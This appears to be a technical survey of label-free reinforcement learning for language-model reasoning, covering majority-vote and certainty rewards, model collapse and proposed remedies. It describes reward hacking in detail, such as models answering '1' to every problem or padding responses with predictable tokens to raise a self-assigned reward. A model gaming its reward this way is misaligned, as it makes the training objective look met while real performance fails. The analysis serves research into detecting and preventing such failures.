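Suppose a model answers 1 to every question. All of its rollouts on each prompt agree, so 1 wins every vote and every rollout gets the full reward of 1. A model that solved every problem on every attempt would get the same reward. If a model is still uncertain and only 60% of its rollouts on a typical problem share the leading answer, its average reward is 0.6. With gold labels, the model that always answers 1 would have an average reward equal to the fraction of problems whose correct answer is 1.

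Shafayat and colleagues conclude that giving the same answer to every problem is an optimal solution to the training objective, and that a model trained for long enough can be expected to learn to do this if it is easier than learning the mathematics. It may well be easier, because always ending with the same number raises agreement on every problem at once, while getting better at geometry raises it only on geometry problems.

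The vote also can't correct the model once it has settled on wrong answers. When all the rollouts in each group agree, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer changes the model. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour.

### SRT's collapse

Shafayat and colleagues saw this drift when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with SRT, their majority-vote method. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a run with gold labels kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 problems by the peak, and none of them twice, so overtraining on repeated problems can't explain the decline.

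As test accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.001, was too weak to prevent this.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every prompt. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5, of which there are 8. The original model began sensibly by finding that the largest square below 2023 is 44². The collapsed model wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Its other responses contained similar stray tokens, which the paper describes as essentially random. The text had become more varied even though every answer was the same, so anyone watching only for a fall in token entropy would have missed this collapse.

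The same model also collapsed on the easier MATH problems, but only after more than two passes through the 12,000 problems, or about 1,500 steps. So the close match between votes and gold labels on MATH, described in the third section, holds only for shorter runs.

In a science example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to every question after 846 steps of majority-vote training, though its reasoning was still coherent. On a problem about dissolving sucrose in 100 grams of water, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote rewards only the final answer, so a model can collapse while keeping much of its ability to solve the problem.

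### Five rewards and how they fail

He et al. compared majority-vote rewards with four certainty rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. With majority votes, test accuracy at first matched or beat that of gold-label training. The self-assigned reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. *Checking the Checkers* reports that reward accuracy in one majority-vote run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Assigning rewards by coin flip would give about 0.5. It also covers another study, in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

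Performance declined most slowly with the majority-vote and self-certainty rewards, and neither caused a collapse within one pass through the data (about 270 steps). Rewarding the probability of the whole sequence made responses very short, as that reward's formula would suggest.

The other two rewards, token entropy and average log-probability, led to repetition. Both are averages over the response, so a model can improve its score by adding text that is easy to predict. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3. If the model adds 1,500 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to about 0.08 and the reward rises, though the solution is no better.

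He et al. suggest that averaging would probably fix the bias towards short responses, though it did not in Jin et al.'s experiments on code. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but a model can still score well by leaving out the uncertain parts of its reasoning.

### Certainty rewards and the loss of second thoughts

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen models with rewards for certainty, using 7,500 MATH problems and 128 problems per update. They based the rewards on self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability, and left majority voting for later work. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level.

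Much of the early gain came from formatting. The table shows how many MATH-500 problems Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly, with and without the required answer format.

| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would count 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, although the model's total had dropped by two. By step 40, the total had fallen by 30. Zhang and colleagues give the final total as 235, but their separate counts add up to 261. They appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers in that row, which makes the decline look almost twice as large as it was.

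They attribute the decline to a loss of words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where the model reconsiders. The model tends to be uncertain about the next token there, so rewarding certainty discourages these words. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with self-certainty as the reward, their frequency in its responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. At first, this may help a rambling model finish its answer. Later, the model may commit to its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

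The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps and was still 0.044 at step 80, so any decline in that model's accuracy after step 20 must have another cause. Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training, which the paper attributes to the model's stronger mathematical knowledge.

Instruction-tuned models gained little. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. The base model started with an entropy of 0.812 and improved markedly. A blend with 15% of the tuned model started at 0.489 and also improved markedly, but a blend with 20% started at 0.436 and barely improved. The researchers conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But a tuned model also follows format instructions better from the start,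 so it has less to gain from the early improvement in formatting. Blending changes both properties at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which one limits the gains.

### How far tuning delays collapse

He and colleagues varied four training settings to see whether a better choice would prevent collapse. These were their results with majority votes:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 gave unstable labels; 1.2 lasted longer than 1.0 but reached a lower peak |
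| Rollouts per problem | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and 220 with 16; stable for one pass with eight or fewer |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |
| Problems per update | Collapse within 20 steps with one; most stable with all 64 |

Voting over more rollouts usually gives more accurate labels, yet it made training collapse sooner. He and colleagues argue that a larger vote strengthens the signal from the majority, so the model sharpens faster. If they are right, improving the labels at each step can still lead to earlier collapse.

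They attribute the last row's result to stale labels. Each step begins with rollouts for 64 problems, so if the model updates on one problem at a time, the final update uses votes collected 63 updates earlier. However, 20 such steps also contain 1,280 updates, more than the roughly 1,000 in their longest-lasting run. The number of updates could account for much of the difference.

That longest run combined all the most stable settings. It still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through DAPO.

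### Why small training sets stay stable

The number of training problems made a much larger difference. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

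Training also stayed stable on the 32 problems from the previous section whose pseudo-labels were nearly all wrong, so correct labels were not the reason for the stability.

He et al. propose that a small training set changes the model only locally, so that it memorises a few answers but keeps its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

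This is weak support for three reasons. The twofold difference in divergence is modest compared with the difference in outcome. The divergence was measured only on each run's own training problems, so it cannot show whether the change was "local", meaning that the model changed less on other problems. And SRT's divergence jumped just as that model collapsed, so the larger divergence may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Even 0.057 may not be small, because it is probably an average per token that adds up over the response. The total must be at least log 2, or about 0.69, to raise an answer's share from half of the rollouts to all of them.

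Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on training with the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model's rollouts soon agreed on almost every problem, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped before the model could start giving the same answer to every problem. With a large set, rollouts keep disagreeing on some problems, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

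Both explanations suggest that test-time training, where a model adapts to the questions it is about to answer, is fairly safe. He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off. But if training on small sets is stable because learning stops, that stability is weak evidence that a loop meant to keep learning from new problems would be stable too.

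The boundary between 128 and 512 is also specific to one model and setup. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 919 older AIME problems for ten passes (about 570 steps) and performed at least as well as it did when trained with gold labels.

### A bias that all problems share

Neither explanation accounts for how an answer first becomes common across problems. A wrong vote on one problem should strengthen that problem's own leading answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models how a small bias could spread across problems that share parameters.

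Suppose there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is common to all of them and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the connection. With three rollouts per vote, the average update on one problem is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is positive when + leads and negative when − leads, so each problem sharpens. Training on all the problems together gives

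$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average over all problems. The first term sharpens the individual problem, and the second moves every problem in the same direction.

If half the problems lean each way, their contributions to the second term cancel. But random sampling soon produces a slight push towards one answer, say +. While the leading answers have less than about 79% of the probability, $F$ increases with $z$. The push then strengthens the lean of problems that favour + and weakens the lean of those that favour −, so $\langle F\rangle$ becomes positive and the push grows. Above about 79%, the effect reverses and the push dies away.

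The outcome is a race. Each problem receives only $1/N$ of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle, and the shared push has more time to grow. If the leading answers all start with log-odds $a$, collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F_{\max}/F(a)\right]}$$

The value 2.6 comes from simulations, and $F_{\max}$ is about 0.096. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers that start at 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems, compared with 536 in simulation. When the leading answers started at 75%, the simulated threshold was 8,740 problems, and models that started above 79% never collapsed.

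The match with the 512-problem runs is a coincidence of the chosen $\lambda$, which Ding did not measure in any pretrained language model. The closest test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to decide whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. A version designed to have no shared push never collapsed, and collapse returned when the push was added back. This is good evidence that the shared push causes collapse in that network. But one network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though its initial confidence implied that it should be stable, so the theory does not yet reliably predict when a real network will collapse.

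The theory fits the earlier finding that wrong votes do little harm when their errors point in unrelated directions. A tendency to give every problem the same answer produces errors that all point in the same direction, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to predict which models will benefit most from reinforcement learning with gold labels. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% under majority-vote training. Across seven OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, the models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from gold-label training. The measure predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1.

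To get results quickly, the experiments used settings that hasten collapse. They took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with gold labels. The models lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps before collapsing. These step counts form two clusters, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models.

Calculating reward accuracy requires gold labels, although the paper says it does not. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that received the reward a gold label would have given, so each answer has to be compared with the correct one. Nobody can identify the collapse step without these labels, even though the model can train without them. At 32 problems per step, following the longest run to its end takes about 6,200 labels, though checking a sample would take fewer.

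The threshold is also extreme. In a batch of 32 problems, a single correct pseudo-label keeps reward accuracy above 3%. Reward accuracy falls below 1% only when every vote in the batch is wrong and nearly all the rollouts agree on the wrong answers. By then the model is useless, so the measure can help compare models but comes far too late for a developer deciding when to stop training. The share of prompts that receive the same answer might work as a substitute without needing labels, but He and colleagues did not test it.

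### Differences between models

Earlier training strongly affected how long models lasted. Reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 0.8 throughout the run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model of the same size. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses improved at first and collapsed later. Every Llama version that He and colleagues tried eventually collapsed.

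Larger models did not stay stable longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the Llama-based OctoThinker series outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

The base models also started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner, whereas *No Free Lunch* found that high-entropy models gained more. These findings are compatible because a high-entropy model can improve quickly at first and still be more vulnerable to collapse later, as the shared-bias theory would predict.

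### Whether collapse is inevitable

Under the assumptions of the sharpening theorem in He et al., agreement on each problem approaches 1, but accuracy need not fall. If the leading answer is correct on 70% of problems at the start, the theorem implies a final accuracy of 70%. He et al. call collapse "not an engineering problem but a fundamental limitation", but the theorem does not show this, so the case for inevitable collapse rests on experiments.

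Those experiments strongly support the narrower conclusion that small base models usually collapse if they train for long enough on fresh votes over a large set of hard problems. Shafayat and colleagues also saw Qwen3-14B-Base collapse on DAPO, so collapse is not limited to the smallest models. But the same model remained stable on MATH and had mixed results on the older AIME problems.

Not every tuning experiment ended in collapse. Self-certainty remained stable at every rollout count that He and colleagues tried, though accuracy hardly improved, and adding a KL penalty prevented its collapse. *Checking the Checkers* cites longer runs elsewhere in which self-certainty did collapse. A stable run might therefore have collapsed with more steps, and a set of failed runs can't show that every possible run would fail.

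Nearly all of these runs also used mathematics problems with short answers, where an answer key makes the drift visible. They do not show how a model would drift from what people want on requests with no correct answer, or how soon anyone would notice.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* treats when label-free training works as an open question, which is fairer than calling drift inevitable. The evidence is still discouraging for training meant to run indefinitely, because the runs that stayed stable either reused a small set of problems or ended after a limited number of passes through a larger one.

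## Ways to limit drift without labels

A model that gives the same answer to every problem gets the full majority-vote reward, so we can test any remedy by asking whether that model would still get the full reward. If it would, the remedy may slow the drift, but a stable run of a few hundred steps does not rule out a later collapse. Developers can also stop training before accuracy falls, but they need gold labels to know when to stop.

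### Taking labels from an older model

Shafayat and colleagues took one majority vote from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every training problem, stored the winning answers, and trained the model to match them. Training was much more stable than with SRT's fresh votes, and accuracy was about as high.

With stored labels, a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on problems whose label is 1. That removes the incentive to give one answer to everything. But training still rewards the model for reproducing every wrong label, and the labels never improve.

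Stored labels also don't guarantee stability. The 1,024-prompt experiment by He and colleagues, described in the fourth section, used fixed labels, and accuracy still fell to zero. But they reused one set of rollouts for all 1,024 updates, while Shafayat and colleagues kept generating new ones, so the stale rollouts are a more likely cause of the failure than the fixed labels.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, let the labels improve slowly. They keep a second copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher's rollouts vote on each problem, and the student (the model in training) earns a reward of 1 for matching that vote. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

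$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ rises from about 0.99 to nearly 1 during the run. On average, each step moves the teacher about 0.5% of the way to the student. After 300 steps, the original parameters still have a weight of about $0.995^{300}$, or 22%, in the teacher.

Collapse is still possible, because the student would earn the full reward if it and the teacher both answered 1 to every problem. It is harder to reach, though, because a student that starts repeating one answer loses reward until the teacher does the same. The runs on DAPO's 14,100 English problems lasted only about 300 steps, or less than three passes through the data. A run ten times as long, with the schedule stretched to match, would be a much harder test because almost nothing of the original model would remain in the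 teacher.

Label accuracy rose steadily during training when the teacher was updated, but stayed nearly flat when the teacher was frozen. With ordinary majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on DAPO, freezing the teacher lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.6% to 78.0%.

Another version of Co-rewarding has a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reword each problem. The vote on the original then supplies the label for the reworded problem, and vice versa. The formula in the second section, which follows He and colleagues, gives a point for matching either vote, but here only the vote on the other wording counts. A model that always answers 1 would still agree with itself under both wordings, so the incentive to give the same answer to every problem remains. Training with this version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

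The table shows single-attempt accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 21.1% | 26.2% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 40.8% | 64.1% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 43.8% | 75.9% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 48.5% | 91.9% |
| Slow teacher and rephrased questions | 79.2% | 49.0% | 90.5% |
| Gold labels | 83.6% | 52.9% | 85.1% |

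I would not read much into the GSM8K column, where the slow teacher appears to beat gold labels by almost seven points. The starting score of 26% probably reflects formatting, since a model that solves 71% of MATH-500 should solve far more of these easier problems. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured 87.0% for the same model before training, and in its experiments the slow teacher and gold labels finished within 0.1 points of each other.

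### Leaving out doubtful problems

Another remedy is to keep the vote but use it only on problems where the model is fairly sure of its answer. Without using gold labels, Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO problems on which the leading answer had the largest vote share. After three passes of training on these problems, the model was about as accurate as one trained with gold labels on all of DAPO.

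Three passes through a third of DAPO take about 1,090 steps. On the full set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, so selecting easy problems clearly delayed the decline. But the same model took about 1,500 steps to collapse on MATH, so this run was too short to show that easy problems prevent collapse. Giving the same answer to every problem still earns the full reward. The paper uses "delays" in its text and "prevents" in a figure caption to describe the selection's effect on reward hacking, and "delays" fits the evidence better.

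The delay fits Ding's model, in which problems share a bias and confident answers are less affected by it. But the reasoning model learns less from easy problems, and the discarded problems are the ones on which it most needs to improve.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) later tested both of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies on DAPO alongside its own method, using Qwen3-4B-Base, and found that neither remedy had much effect.

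| Training | Mean of four mathematics tests | MMLU-STEM | GPQA Diamond | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 58.3% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 40.0% | 59.4% | 33.6% | 42.2% |
| Majority vote, easy problems | 40.4% | 60.5% | 34.9% | 42.8% |
| Stored labels | 40.7% | 59.4% | 34.5% | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 80.9% | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| Gold labels | 49.0% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 51.4% |

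### Changing how votes become rewards

RESTRAIN keeps all the problems but gives less weight to doubtful votes. It treats every answer in the group as a possible label, calculates a GRPO loss for each, and combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = u_x \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(x, a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of rollouts that end in answer $a_j$, $g$ is an increasing function, and $u_x$ is a weight for the whole problem.

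To see the effect, suppose that each weight $w_j$ simply equals the vote share $f_j$. Working through GRPO's normalisation, the combined advantage of a rollout with answer $a_j$ is $\sqrt{f_j/(1-f_j)}$ minus a constant that is the same for every answer to the problem. In the clustered example from the second section, a wrong answer has 45% of the rollouts and the correct one has 40%. Let three other wrong answers have 5% each. The advantages are:

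| Answer | Majority vote | Weighted by vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 45% | +1.11 | +0.14 |
| Correct, 40% | −0.90 | +0.05 |
| Wrong, 5% each | −0.90 | −0.54 |

The update now reinforces the correct answer instead of suppressing it, though it still reinforces the wrong answer more. A correct answer that is further behind in votes gets less help. In the example with eight rollouts, where the correct answer has two votes against five, its advantage changes from −1.29 to −0.42, so it still becomes less likely.

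RESTRAIN also treats every answer as wrong if the leading answer has fewer than a set number of votes, and gives all the rollouts the same negative advantage. The problem weight $u_x$ depends on how strongly the original model's rollouts agreed. Yu and colleagues calculated this weight once, before training; updating it during training gave worse results.

None of these methods removes the incentive to collapse. If the model answers 1 to every question, no other answer gets any votes, and the penalty for low agreement never applies. That penalty even adds to the incentive, because the model can avoid it by giving the same answer more often.

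On the mathematics tests, RESTRAIN achieved 80% of the gain from training on gold labels. Across all six tests it achieved 97%, but only because it beat gold labels on the two science tests, including by seven points on MMLU-STEM. The training problems were all mathematics, so I suspect the science scores depend more on how the model handles multiple-choice questions than on what it learned about science.

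Dual Consensus changes the vote itself. Du and colleagues assume that a correct answer is more likely than a popular mistake to survive a disturbance to the model. At each step, they first collect an ordinary group of rollouts. They then copy the model and take one gradient step on the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each token in those rollouts. This makes the copy less likely to repeat its most confident choices. The copy produces a second group, and the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares:

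$$y^* = \arg\max_a \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Suppose the first group again has five votes for 12, two for 15 and one for 9. If the copy gives one vote to 12, three to 15 and the rest to answers absent from the first group, 12 scores 0.21 and 15 scores 0.30, so the label is now 15. Rollouts that answer 15 earn 1, those that answer 12, the first group's majority, earn 0.5, and the others earn 0.

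This can let a correct minority answer win, but not once the first group is unanimous, because the harmonic mean is zero for any answer missing from either group. The method also trains on the copy's rollouts when recent agreement is above one half. If the model always answers 1 and the copy produces both 1 and other answers, the other answers earn zero reward and training makes them less likely. Ordinary majority voting would at least have stopped changing the model at that point.

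Du and colleagues trained for two passes through DAPO's English problems. Their method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy over eight tests from 44.9% to 50.9%, compared with 50.2% for majority voting and 53.5% for gold labels. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 47.4% with their method, 46.4% with majority voting and 47.8% with gold labels. Majority voting alone produced 82% of the gold-label gain for this model, but only 31% in Yu and colleagues' experiments with the same model and nearly the same training problems.

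The two papers used different sets of tests, but both included MATH-500. Yu and colleagues' gold-label run reached 85.0% on it, and Du and colleagues' reached 76.8%. Whether a method "nearly matches" gold labels therefore depends heavily on how well the gold-label run went.

### Rewarding varied reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, reward unusual reasoning so that correct minority answers stay available for later votes. Their method, EVOL-RL, uses a separate model to turn each chain of reasoning into a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. Each rollout gets a novelty score $\tilde u_i$ between 0 and 1, relative to the others on the same side of the vote:

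$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A majority rollout therefore always gets a higher reward than a minority one, even if its reasoning is ordinary. The method also adds a small reward for high token entropy and relaxes GRPO's clipping so that rare but successful rollouts can gain more probability.

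Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the questions of MATH-500 and tested it on AIME 2024. Majority voting left pass@1 at 10.0% and lowered pass@16 from 32.4% to 28.0%. EVOL-RL raised pass@1 to 19.0% and pass@16 to 43.2%. Without its novelty reward, pass@16 was 27.0%. When they trained on AIME 2024 instead, removing the entropy reward lowered performance more than removing the novelty reward, so which reward matters more depends on the training set.

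Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one rollout was right when the vote was wrong. Over 180 steps, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with majority voting but stayed at about 50% with EVOL-RL. With EVOL-RL, the vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 also kept rising after it had levelled off with majority voting. They caution that keeping a correct alternative does not guarantee it will eventually win the vote.

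Some of the benefit may come from longer reasoning. By step 105, EVOL-RL's responses averaged 1,983 tokens, compared with 488 for the majority-vote model. EVOL-RL's additions also raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points when the model was trained on gold labels, so a fair comparison between votes and gold labels would have to include them in both runs.

Varied reasoning does not prevent a model from giving the same answer to every problem. SRT's collapsed model wrote almost random text before each boxed 1, and a novelty score might well rate that text highly. Another risk is that EVOL-RL keeps changing the model after a unanimous vote, because it rescales novelty within each group and so the advantages don't vanish. Majority-vote training on a small set, by contrast, eventually stops changing the model. The 180 steps, at eight problems each, covered MATH-500 only about three times.

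### Learning from whole solutions

A vote reduces a long solution to a reward of 1 or 0. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, use the winning solution itself. Their method, CANON, works as follows:

1. The model produces 32 rollouts for a problem, and a program finds the most common answer.
2. Among the rollouts with that answer, the program picks the one with the highest average token log-probability.
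3. A frozen copy of the model reads this solution as a reference. It then goes through all 32 rollouts and calculates, at every position, which token it would expect next.
4. The model learns to make similar predictions without seeing the reference.

A rollout that reached a different answer now provides information about where its reasoning departed from the reference, instead of a single 0. The reference may be the one that is wrong.

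Gkountouras and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 83 AMC problems for one pass, or about a dozen updates. Accuracy on those problems rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Majority-vote reinforcement learning reached 70.3% and took 8.1 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 for their method. Giving the frozen copy a solution checked against the gold answer raised the result only slightly, to 76.9%.

CANON avoids drift mainly by stopping early. The first pass has no feedback loop because the original model supplies all the rollouts and guidance. A second pass with new votes added at most one point, and a third reversed the gain. On problems where the model was initially confident but wrong, even the first pass made it worse. CANON looks like a cheap way to improve a model once, but these results are discouraging for repeated use.

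CANON may not suit stronger models either. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered three Qwen3 models' average accuracy on five mathematics contests by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 68% of AIME 2025 before training, compared with 30% for the model Gkountouras and colleagues used, so it had less to gain from its own consensus.

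Wu and colleagues drop the vote altogether. In their method, TT-RSI, the model writes a solution $a_1$ to a question $q$, reads it as "a previous attempt", with no hint about whether it is correct, and solves the problem again to produce $a_2$. Two main losses turn these attempts into training:

$$L_{\text{ans}} = D\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid q, a_1)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big), \qquad L_{\text{ref}} = D\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid q, a_2)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a_1)\big)$$

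Here $\pi_0$ is the frozen original model, and $D$ measures how much two sets of next-token predictions differ. The loss $L_{\text{ans}}$ trains the model to answer as the original model would after reading one attempt. The loss $L_{\text{ref}}$ trains it to revise $a_1$ as though it had already read $a_2$. A third loss uses $a_2$ to guide the first answer directly.

Whether revision helps depends on two rates. Let $f$ be the chance that it fixes a wrong answer and $b$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. If accuracy starts at $p$, one revision changes it to

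$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

Revision improves accuracy when $f(1-p) > bp$, where $p$ is the model's current accuracy, $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $b$ is the fraction of correct answers that it makes wrong. If $f$ and $b$ stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy toward $f/(f+b)$. With $f = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, the limit is 80%, so one revision raises a model at 60% to 65% but lowers a model at 90% to 87.5%.

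Wu and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, training moves the model's first attempt towards what the original model would produce after endless revision. These losses don't reward agreement, so a constant answer has no built-in advantage. But the proof also implies that improvement is limited by the original model's tendencies to correct wrong answers and to change right answers to wrong ones. The frozen model could also copy mistakes from the attempt it reads.

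In the experiments, training raised average single-attempt accuracy by about 4 to 7 points, compared with 1 to 2 for majority-vote reinforcement learning. Adding repeated revision at test time brought the total gains to 12 to 16 points. Wu and colleagues trained separately on each contest, which has only about 30 problems. Majority voting is usually stable on sets that small, so the experiments provide little evidence about drift in a long training run on fresh problems.

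### Checks from outside the vote

The methods described so far take their evidence from the model's own solutions. *JURY-RL* (2026) adds a formal check of the rollouts' majority answer, using a verifier based on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the verifier confirms the answer, only the rollouts that gave it earn the reward. If the result is inconclusive, the method discards the majority answer and uses a substitute reward that averages zero but still varies between rollouts, so that training can continue.

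This does remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer, as long as the Lean statement means the same as the original question. If a problem's answer is 8, no valid proof will show that it is 1. In experiments on mathematics, code and general tasks, *JURY-RL* was more stable than other label-free methods, performed about as well as training with gold labels and did better on pass@k.

The method depends on how many answers the verifier can confirm. Problems that are hard to state or prove in Lean provide no verified reward, and people may be unable to supply gold labels for them either.

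He and colleagues tried a check that uses fewer resources on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. Finding such an expression can take many attempts, but checking one is easy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then was prompted a second time to check the numbers and the arithmetic and answer true or false.

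The paper is unclear about which verdict became the reward. The researchers say in one place that they used the "ground truth scoring function" for "reward score computation", which would make this ordinary training with a correct checker. Elsewhere, they call the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training". The second reading is almost certainly right, because they also report that reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and then settled above 0.5. If the scoring function had supplied the rewards, their accuracy would have stayed at 100%.

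On that reading, the result is encouraging, since true accuracy kept rising even after the dip and both models did much better than with a certainty reward. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. It worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version worked with only one of them.

Self-verification removes the reward for mere agreement on an answer such as 1, because 1 is not a valid solution to most puzzles. It instead rewards any solution that the model accepts. He and colleagues argue that an external check stays equally reliable as the model improves. This holds for a program that evaluates arithmetic, but it may not hold for a model checking its own work, because training could also make the model more willing to answer "true".

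## How much a small set of human labels adds

Without labels, a developer can slow drift but cannot measure it. A small set of labelled examples, called a seed, lets the developer partly measure drift, and the loop can also train on it. Several papers report that 1% to 20% of the usual labels are enough to approach or beat full labelling. Their experiments suggest that adding a few correct labels to a large pool of self-made ones does little by itself. The gains are larger when the method also finds and removes self-made labels that are likely to be wrong.

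### What a method saves

A method is data-efficient if it reaches a given level of performance with less of some input. That input can be gold answers, preference labels, prompts or computation, and a method that uses less of one may use more of another.

Suppose a lab wants to train on 10,000 problems with 16 rollouts each. It could collect the problems from people, or have the model write them from 500 examples and keep the one in four on which the rollouts agree to a suitable degree.

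| Approach | Problems from people | Gold answers | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Majority votes | 10,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Gold labels for one problem in five, votes for the rest | 10,000 | 2,000 | 160,000 |
| Model-written problems with votes | 500 | 0 | 640,000 |

The last approach needs 95% fewer human-written problems and no answers, but it takes four times as many rollouts because the model must attempt a problem before the program can reject it.

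### Stopping before the decline

The simplest use of gold labels is to decide when to stop training, which leaves the training loop unchanged. Shafayat and colleagues did this for SRT, using accuracy on a held-out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its maximum at the chosen stopping step, since all of them peaked at nearly the same time.

So few problems cannot locate the peak exactly. With one attempt at each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four points. That is still precise enough to catch a collapse, because a model that answers 1 to everything will fail any mathematics test. The same problems would be much less useful for detecting a gradual decline in something else, such as the model's writing quality.

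Early stopping preserves the gain that the votes have already produced, which on DAPO was about 60% of the gain from gold labels. It gives the model almost no information about the answers, because the labels affect the result only through the choice of checkpoint, and choosing one checkpoint out of 100 conveys less than seven bits. It also ends the training, so it cannot by itself support a loop meant to keep running.

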